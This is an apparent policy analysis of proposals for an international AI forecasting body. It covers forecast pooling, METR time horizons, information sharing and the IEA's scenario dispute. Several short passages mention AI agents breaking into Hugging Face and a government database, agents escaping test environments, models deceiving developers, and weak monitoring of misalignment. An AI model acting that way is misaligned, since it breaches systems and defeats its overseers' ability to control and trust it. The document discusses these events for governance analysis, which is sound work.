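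AMIS tries to prevent panic by sharing figures on harvests, trade and stocks, so that governments can see whether a shortage is real before they react. In 2007 and 2008, several governments feared shortages and restricted food exports, which pushed prices up further and frightened others into doing the same. AMIS faced an early test in 2012, when drought ruined much of the American maize crop and prices reached records. Governments did not repeat the earlier wave of export bans. AMIS probably deserves some of the credit, though rice was also plentiful that year.

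The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) had less influence in 2022, when India, a participant, banned most wheat exports after Russia invaded Ukraine. Better information can stop a government from acting on a false fear, but it does little when the government correctly sees that food prices are rising and wants to protect its own consumers. AMIS also has an easier forecasting task than an AI body would, because harvests follow a calendar, satellites can photograph the fields, and people can weigh the crop at the end of each season.

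Both cases partly support the argument for a network. Governments set these bodies up quickly, without treaties, and both have lasted more than a decade. But each has a standing secretariat, as a new organisation would. A small office inside an existing institution could serve as the secretariat for an AI network at modest cost.

### Preparing now, agreeing after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any design, light or heavy, can overcome the current political obstacles. They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Many other countries care more about getting AI than restricting it. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. The opportunity would be brief, so Wilkinson and colleagues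 urge governments to prepare for it.

The paper compares three past crises to find out when a shock produces lasting rules. It concludes that such rules are most likely when the crisis harms all major powers alike, everyone agrees on the cause, the public accepts the relevant experts' authority, and suitable institutions already exist. The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions, but COVID-19 did not, despite its scale.

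Wilkinson and colleagues' third case is WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), had not installed it. More than a third of NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, had files encrypted. Some others shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. By the first evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The attack cost the NHS £92 million and the world economy an estimated $8 billion.

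The recently founded National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the British response with private companies, largely through informal contacts, which it could do because people trusted its technical knowledge. The government later centralised its handling of cyber crises and added cyberattacks to the work of its main emergency unit. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a ready procedure.

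They partly credit the attack with clarifying that states should not target hospitals and other critical infrastructure. But they date the relevant UN norms to 2015, two years before WannaCry, so the attack at most strengthened an existing agreement. The case is good evidence that a competent national agency helps in a crisis, but weak evidence that crises lead to new international rules.

Their recommendations cover treaties, powers and channels of communication. Governments would draft treaties now, agreeing on the scope, main obligations and wording, and postpone the hardest arguments over enforcement, cost and sovereignty until adoption. The drafts would be modular, so states could adopt a section on AI-enabled biological weapons, for instance, without first agreeing on financial markets. The precedent is a US-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases.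 The draft was ready years before governments reached political agreement and adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This is a fair example of a prepared text saving time, but postponing the hardest questions means ministers must answer them during an emergency.

Governments would give themselves domestic emergency powers with triggers set in advance. Subject to scrutiny and judicial limits, officials could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and activate international channels. AI institutes would keep their research role and gain formal duties in a crisis. Their network would host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence. Developers would build in circuit breakers, which interrupt dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which pause or shut down a system. Kill switches are useful for models that run in their developers'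 data centres, but not for stolen or downloaded copies.

The paper recommends diplomatic hotlines like the one between Moscow and Washington, direct contacts among technical experts, and trusted channels for companies to alert governments. It also suggests joint investigations into the causes of incidents and regular exercises to practise the response.

These recommendations are hard to use as an argument against founding a body now, because somebody has to update the drafts as the technology changes, run the exercises and answer the hotline. Governments could divide this work among existing offices, but it is much the same as a secretariat's work. The founding of the IEA after the 1973 embargo also weakens the argument for waiting, since the agency relied on the OECD's existing staff and building.

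### If the crisis comes too late or divides governments

Waiting for a crisis works only if the crisis is bad enough to change minds but not so bad that governments can't recover from it. Governments could recover from the oil embargo because supplies returned and they could prepare for the next shortage. They might not recover from an AI crisis. For example, if thieves copied a dangerous model and distributed it, governments couldn't recover every copy by signing a treaty later. AI may also keep advancing during negotiations, which took even the IEA's founders eleven months.

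A crisis could also drive the major powers further apart. The United States formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry only in December 2017, seven months after the attack, and an AI incident could be harder to trace. A criminal in one country might modify a Chinese open-weight model, run it on rented American servers and attack hospitals in Europe. Each government would have grounds to blame another, and none would be eager to open its own companies' records. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise expect little from crises whose origins are disputed or that offer a convenient culprit. Preparation cannot ensure that a crisis harms rivals equally. Joint investigations by allied institutes could help allies agree, but Beijing would have little reason to trust their conclusions.

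The incidents of 2026 were a small-scale test of the theory. In the months after the paper appeared, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and accessed an Australian government database. Governments and companies responded with the White House accord, a Security Council briefing and the Paris Call, none of which created binding international duties. Supporters of the theory can reasonably reply that these incidents did far too little damage to count as the kind of crisis they mean. But if only a catastrophe would be enough, the strategy is a poor substitute for earlier agreement, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves call it "explicitly second-best".

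### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement over a new body is about values, such as how much independence a country should give up for safety. Much of the rest depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Can anyone forecast AI well enough for governments to act on the result? If not, a forecasting body would mostly give an official stamp to guesswork, and Kratsios's complaint about speculative risks would have more force.
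- Will companies and governments disclose what they know, including what embarrasses them or helps a rival? The Paris Call assumes that its signatories will do so voluntarily, while supporters of inspections assume that many will not.
- Can governments recognise an AI emergency in time and do something useful about it together? A club, a universal body and a set of draft treaties would all achieve little if the only effective step were for one government to order one company to switch off a model.
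- Can a permanent body survive changes of government and still keep up with the technology? Advocates of networks doubt that a single organisation can adapt fast enough, but a network without a staff of its own may not hold together.

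## Whether AI can be forecast well enough for pooling to help

Ten governments that combine their AI forecasts won't necessarily know much more than one, because pooling reduces the errors that differ between forecasters but not the errors they all share. The usefulness of a forecasting body for AI would therefore depend on how accurate its members' forecasts are and how much their errors differ.

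### When averaging reduces error

Suppose several governments each estimate the length of the software tasks that AI agents will be able to complete a year from now. Some guess too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels in the average. The more correlated their errors are, the less cancels.

Assume that the forecasts are right on average and that each has the same error variance s², meaning its average squared error. Assume also that the errors of any two forecasts have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n forecasts then has this error variance:

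Variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from squaring the average of n errors. This gives n terms with an expected value of s² and n(n − 1) terms with an expected value of rs², all divided by n². The table gives the result as a multiple of s². Only the (1 − r)/n part shrinks as more forecasters join.

| Forecasts averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
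| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

The typical error is the square root of the variance, so averaging ten forecasts cuts it by 47% when r is 0.2, but by only 9% when r is 0.8. At r = 0.8, adding forecasts from another ninety governments would barely help. Adding a single forecast with unrelated errors would help much more, because averaging it equally with the mean of the original ten would reduce the variance from 0.82s² to about 0.46s².

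The formula leaves out bias. If all ten governments expect AI to progress half as fast as it does, their average will be just as wrong.

### Why governments would make the same mistakes

Governments publish too few AI forecasts for anyone to measure r, but it is probably high because even separate teams of government analysts would draw on much the same evidence. For example, they could all rely on a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a research synthesis supported by many governments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

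Their tests would overlap too. METR (2026) describes Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, as widely adopted. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in it would affect every institute that used it. Governments would also study the same few developers, and many of their analysts would use those developers' models to help write the forecasts.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it, and people differ a good deal in speed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, calculated that a systematic error as large as these differences would move the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Every forecast based on METR's results would share that error. The growth rate was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

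### Capability trends over the next few months

METR's measure is called a time horizon. METR times human experts on a task, runs each AI model on it several times, and fits a curve that relates success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

Chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% success has only a two-hour horizon at 80%, so forecasters have to state which success rate they mean. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can work unattended.

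METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

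The choice between those two rates matters more for longer-range forecasts. Starting from 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months gives about 270 hours after one year, while doubling every seven months gives about 90. After two years, the figures are roughly 2,700 and 290 hours, so the gap grows from about threefold to about ninefold.

Current AI capabilities are also uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Cotra then raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By METR's November figure, her January forecast was closer than her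 revision, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. A forecasting body would have the same trouble scoring its forecasts if it changed its tests partway through.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked how long a task, measured by the time it takes a human, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That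 result covered most of the increase forecast for the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, tested how well extrapolation predicts AI progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at an earlier date, checked how well each predicted the following months, mainly the next six, and then repeated the test from later dates. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures, including METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration apparently came when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best fit gave these models their own trend, two to three times as steep as the one for other models. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so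 Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

In November 2026 the index rose above even the faster trend, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 against a previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is a single data point. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic also suggests a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, an index that used to gain 10 points a year would gain between 13 and 30. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

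Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark may reveal little about practical use. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree is the same amount of heat. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

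Benchmark scores can also overstate how well models do real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two highest scorers on Epoch's own index, on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. METR likewise asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, both at 80% success. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to convert index scores into horizons, but conversion error alone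 probably can't explain a gap that large.

### Dates for broad milestones, and effects on society

Forecasts of broad milestones are much less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

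The 2050 date applies only if the milestone arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. Half the probability also lies outside a 26-year span. A treaty negotiator who heard only "2050" might think there was plenty of time, but the same experts gave roughly a one-in-five chance of arrival by 2039.

No one can score the 2050 forecast for decades, but some older predictions can already be checked. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters. They predicted when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. According to the institute, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%.

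The usual measure of such a miss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored 0.95 on this question and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question can't show that a group forecasts badly, but the tournament and the 2026 survey both underestimated the pace of progress, and averaging more opinions from the same groups would not have corrected that.

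Social effects are even harder to forecast, because people may still disagree afterwards about what happened. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that compares technologies with one another. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. These answers show how seriously experts take AI, but nobody could objectively score them in 2040. People also disagree about whether the effects will be good. Among experts, 57.5% expect a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

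Forecasters can make the subject more manageable by asking what would follow if a particular change occurred. In a pilot survey of this kind by METR (2025) and the institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the consequences of several hypothetical jumps in AI's research ability. Eighteen people are too few to settle anything, but the method separates disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects on society.

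### What weather and energy forecasters can check

Weather services have an unusually good way to find out how wrong their forecasts are, because they can compare each one with the next day's readings. Under WMO's data policy, members exchange core observations free of charge. The rules for the basic global network call for hourly readings from land stations and twice-daily balloon measurements. National services send these readings to global centres, which run computer models too expensive for most countries and send forecasts back. A poor country that keeps its weather stations running therefore gets far more than it contributes.

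This daily correction has steadily improved forecasts. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of useful range per decade. According to the US National Hurricane Center's records, its three-day forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position missed by more than 200 nautical miles on average in the early 1990s, and by about 100 in recent seasons. Weather services also make less specific forecasts at longer ranges. They predict tomorrow's temperature, but for next spring they give only the chance of a warm or wet season.

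An AI body would have far fewer outcomes to learn from than a weather service, which can check a three-day forecast every day at thousands of stations. METR's first series covered only 33 models. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of them, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

Energy is a more worrying comparison, because solar power, like AI, improved and spread very quickly. In one scenario in the IEA's 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) found that it had passed that level by January 2015. The International Renewable Energy Agency put capacity at the end of 2024 at more than 1,800 gigawatts, ten times the projection.

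The IEA's solar projections stayed too low for many years, partly because they assumed that annual installations would level off, when they kept growing. The projections were scenarios based on stated policies, not predictions, but new policies alone don't explain an error that keeps going in the same direction. The agency had good data and a permanent staff, so an AI body with both could make the same mistake. Comparing each new edition with the previous ones would at least have made the pattern obvious. The US Energy Information Administration, the energy department's statistics office, regularly publishes such a comparison for its own projections.

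AI forecasters are in a weaker position than forecasters in either field. OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* notes that AI research has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting, and that experts' estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries. Researchers can extrapolate current trends, but they have no accepted theory of when those trends will change.

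### What machine forecasters would add

AI systems have recently become good forecasters themselves. Metaculus, a platform where people predict public events, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the combined ranking.

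Other contests gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August, with one in the lead. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters.

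The ForecastBench result needs qualifying because some questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters and found none that clearly beat the price it had been given, while 442 did worse. A bot that repeats the price can look as good as an expert, but it adds nothing to a pool that already includes the price.

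Bots would help an intergovernmental body mainly by letting a few staff forecast hundreds of questions every day, including minor ones that no ministry would pay an expert to consider. Staff could then see which forecasts had moved after a new model came out. Bots also write down their reasoning, so officials could check whether a forecast rested on a claim they knew to be false. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, publishes probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' explanations.

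Many bots use the same few underlying models and read the same news, so a hundred of them could have highly correlated errors and add less independent judgment than a hundred separate forecasters would. Their quality also varies widely. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, while the best ten were almost level. A body should therefore choose a few bots with good records, preferably built on different models, and keep human forecasters who reason from different starting points. The contests also covered events that people could verify within months, so their results give little reason to trust a bot's forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

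### What to pool now, and how to score it

The evidence supports pooling measurements and short-range probabilities now, but not setting a single official date for a broad milestone. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that government involvement in drafting can dilute findings, especially when the text assigns likelihoods to uncertain futures. Members could avoid much of the bargaining over these likelihoods by publishing their separate estimates next to the average.

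| Output | Range | What the body would publish | How it would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and compute totals | Present | Raw figures with error margins | Another institute repeats a sample of the tests |
| Capability trends | 3 to 12 months | Each member's probabilities and the average | Brier scores, and how often results fall inside stated ranges |
| Broad milestones | Years to decades | The full spread of expert dates | Scores on intermediate steps, and a record of revisions |
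| Social effects | Years | Scenarios tied to measurable indicators, such as employment in particular jobs | Annual comparison with the indicators |

A forecast three to twelve months ahead may not give governments enough time to pass a law, but it is long enough to prepare a testing team or warn hospitals about a likely jump in cyberattack ability. The body would have to update these forecasts at least every quarter.

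The body should fix the wording of each question and the test that will settle it before anyone forecasts, so that the forecasts can be scored. If a test becomes too easy, as METR's did, the staff should run the old and new versions together for a while so that earlier forecasts remain comparable. Members should submit their numbers before seeing anyone else's, because forecasters who have heard a confident colleague tend to move towards that colleague's answer, which raises r.

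A score means little without a baseline. The obvious one is a continuation of the recent trend, and a market price can serve as another where one exists. If the body's average Brier score were 0.15 and the baseline's 0.20, its forecasts would be 25% better by this measure. If its forecasts were no more accurate than a straight line drawn through METR's chart, governments could save money by using the trend line instead.

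The staff would also need to forecast many questions before their accuracy could be judged. Metaculus's professional forecasters answered about a hundred in spring 2026, and even that many did not show a clear difference in accuracy between them and the bots. A body that forecast five headline events a year would take decades to learn whether its forecasts were good. Publishing every score would make it easier to notice if a government had pressed the staff to change a forecast.

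With enough scored questions, the body could estimate r, the correlation between its members' errors. If r were near 0.8, recruiting more governments would hardly improve the forecasts. The money would be better spent on a new set of tests from a team that doesn't use METR's tasks, or on records of how AI performs in ordinary workplaces.

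## Whether information will be shared, and who controls the forecast

Forecasters outside the AI companies mostly study public models, but developers also have models they have not released. Anthropic's risk report for July 2026, for example, covered an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, a model three months ahead of any public model has a time horizon about 1.8 times the longest that outsiders can measure. Unless developers disclosed such models, a forecasting body would base its forecasts on outdated figures.

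Even if the data were good, a government that disliked a forecast could press the body to change it. The International Energy Agency has faced such pressure in public over its energy scenarios.

### What a body would need, and why others hold it back

| Information | What it adds to a forecast | Why its holder keeps it back |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for unreleased models | The true starting point of a trend | Rivals learn what is possible, and regulators may step in before release |
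| Training plans | The size and timing of the next models | They reveal strategy to competitors and investors |
| Incidents | Which failures are becoming more common | Lawsuits, embarrassment, and copycat attacks before a fix is ready |
| Compute | A limit on how many large models developers can train and run | Contracts with customers, and secrecy about government sites |
| Intelligence about foreign developers | A check on what companies declare | It may expose a spy or a method of surveillance |

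The usual way to protect a company's figures is to publish only a total. This works for oil, where many companies report under rules that protect their customer lists and individual sales, but frontier AI has few developers. Suppose three developers plan to use a total of 100 units of compute next year, and the body publishes only that figure. A developer planning to use 45 can work out that its two rivals plan to use 55. If a chip supplier has told it that one rival plans to use 30, it knows that the other plans to use 25. Statistical offices often withhold a total when fewer than three companies contribute to it or one company dominates it. An AI body would probably have to publish wide ranges, or wait until the plans were no longer sensitive.

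Companies would also want something in return. Incident reports are the easiest to trade, because a developer that learns how an agent escaped from a rival's test environment can check its own. Training plans are harder to trade, because sharing them would mainly benefit governments and competitors.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Some developers already show confidential material to outsiders. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk assessment. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and also used published evidence and its own tests.

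METR's October 2026 review shows how much the confidential part can matter. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version persuaded METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

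A government that read only the public version would have reached much the same conclusion about the risk in July, but it would have been too confident about the next model. When models become more capable, governments can no longer rely on their limited ability for reassurance, so monitoring matters more.

METR tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated publicly that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An international body could do the same, so that readers would know whether withheld information had affected the result, even though they could not see it.

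The pilot is also evidence that competitors will share confidential information with the same outside organization. However, participation was voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a review can decline the next one. All four developers are also American, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust METR's assessment of an American company.

### How international organisations keep secrets

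Governments may withhold information to avoid revealing how they obtained it. The United States, for example, might discover that a foreign laboratory had secretly trained a dangerous model but not announce it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied this problem in nuclear intelligence in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They compiled data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at shielding intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

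That result comes from one organisation, whose main reforms followed the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme. Both events could have made governments more willing to share even without the reforms. Carnegie and Carson's later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to trade disputes, foreign investment and war crimes. The trade and investment cases may be closer to AI because the secrets involved are often commercial.

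International bodies have protected secrets in several ways:

- **Closed meetings.** In February 1993 the nuclear agency's board saw American satellite photographs of suspected North Korean waste sites in a closed session.
- **Restricted readers.** Panels that settle trade disputes can limit who reads a company's confidential figures.
- **Information used only as a lead.** Governments could give prosecutors at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia information that the prosecutors could not reveal without consent. The prosecutors used it to look for other evidence.

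Governments can arrange closed meetings and lists of approved readers among themselves. But they need a trusted secretariat to turn a secret lead into a finding that others will believe, because somebody has to judge the lead, look for independent evidence and publish a conclusion without exposing the source. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents suggesting that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff established within weeks that the documents were forged. A committee of governments would have found it much harder to tell the United States this.

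For AI, the secretariat might receive a tip that a widely available model could help design a biological weapon. It could ask two national AI institutes to test for that ability without telling them where the tip came from, and then publish only their results.

Carnegie and Carson also found that secrecy gives leverage to governments that supply intelligence, and conflicts with international organisations' commitment to openness. If most tips came from Washington, the secretariat would probably spend most of its time on Chinese laboratories. Staff can also betray trust. In 1999 newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to spy, which badly damaged the inspectors' credibility. An AI secretariat that borrowed its staff from ministries would face the same suspicion.

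### Reporting duties and borders

Governments have begun to make some of this reporting compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ calculations in training, which gives the Commission early notice of some training plans. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives them 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

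California's law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours. California also requires the largest developers to send its emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Few other laws cover unreleased models so directly.

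These laws define incidents differently. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers models that deceive their developers outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were under evaluation and injured nobody, so California's law may not have required a report. The European code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits that case better. If a forecasting body added the two sets of reports together, its total would mix different kinds of incidents.

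The law also limits who can receive the reports. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. An international secretariat isn't a national regulator, so it would probably need a separate legal basis. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the state's legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymised summary each year, which any country can read, though much of the information will be months old.

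Members could fix this by amending their laws to make the body an authorised recipient. The body could also sign agreements with companies, which can usually disclose their own incidents to anyone. Agreements would be quicker, but companies could withdraw from them.

### The dispute over the IEA's scenarios

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* consists of scenarios, but governments and newspapers often read them as forecasts. The main scenarios differ in what they assume about policy. The table below gives their definitions from *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article (Evans, 2026), and warming figures for this century from the *Outlook*'s 2025 edition.

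| Scenario | Assumption | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Governments keep only the measures already in law | 2.9 °C |
| Stated Policies | Governments also carry out firmly developed plans | 2.5 °C |
| Net Zero | Works backwards from limiting warming to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 1.5 °C |

The agency dropped its Current Policies scenario in 2020 after criticism from campaigners, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025). Readers who wanted a baseline then used the Stated Policies scenario, which showed demand for oil and gas peaking before 2030. In 2022, ministers from the member countries gave the agency a "new guiding principle" of supporting efforts to reach net zero emissions by mid-century.

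The scenarios soon affected an American policy dispute. In January 2024 the Biden administration paused new permits for exports of liquefied natural gas. *Restoring the International Energy Agency's Energy Security Mission* (2024), a report by Republican staff of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, complained that the administration had relied on the IEA's projected peak in gas demand. The US government's own energy statisticians expected demand to grow until 2050. The report called for the IEA to bring back a "business as usual" baseline and make all its data and methods free.

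Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, warned in July 2025 that the United States might leave the International Energy Agency. That November the agency brought back its Current Policies scenario, in which oil and gas demand rises until 2050. Fatih Birol, its executive director, said political and economic uncertainty had prompted the decision, not American pressure, according to Bloomberg's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026). The agency also said it had discussed its approach with all its member governments and that they wanted several scenarios.

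That did not satisfy Wright. On 19 February 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Paris, he said the United States would use all its pressure to make the agency abandon its net zero agenda "in the next year or so". Reuters' *US Energy Secretary Wright pressures IEA to quit net zero agenda* (2026) reported this as a one-year deadline. Carbon Brief relayed a Bloomberg report that the meeting was the first in nine years to end without a joint communiqué. The chair's summary, issued instead, recorded that "a large majority" of ministers had stressed the energy transition. *A quiet climate retreat at IEA* (Storrow and Schonhardt, 2026) noted that the summary mentioned climate change only twice.

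At the time, Birol said the agency had not decided whether to keep the Net Zero scenario. The outlook published in November 2026 kept it, along with Stated Policies and Current Policies. Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little from the previous year, despite the Hormuz crisis. The agency also added a case in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis and oil and gas decline faster.

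The United States is still a member of the IEA. In September 2026 Wright repeated that the country would either reform the agency or leave, but said he strongly preferred reform (Reuters, *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues*, in Offshore Engineer, 2026). The founding treaty requires twelve months' notice to leave, so if the United States gave notice at the February 2027 deadline, it would remain a member until early 2028. The United States also continues to use the agency. *IEA speeds up oil stock release to curb global fuel prices* (Merino, 2026) reported in October that the IEA was speeding up its oil release after American pressure.

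### Advocacy or capture

Wright accuses the IEA of acting as a "climate advocacy organization". The Senate staff report argues in more detail that the agency replaced a neutral baseline with one built on plans that governments had not carried out, and made optimistic assumptions about electric cars. It also objects that the agency assumed the same economic growth in every scenario, which hides the cost of reaching net zero. Supporters of the agency's climate work sometimes agree that it has a cause. President Macron of France praised it in 2024 as "our armed wing for implementing the Paris Agreement".

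The criticism of the baseline is fair, since governments often fail to carry out their plans. But the Current Policies scenario isn't neutral either, because it assumes that no government will adopt a new energy or climate policy for 25 years. The agency's governing board had also approved the climate work, so the staff were not acting on their own. And the agency's solar projections were too low for years, which is evidence against a consistent bias towards clean energy.

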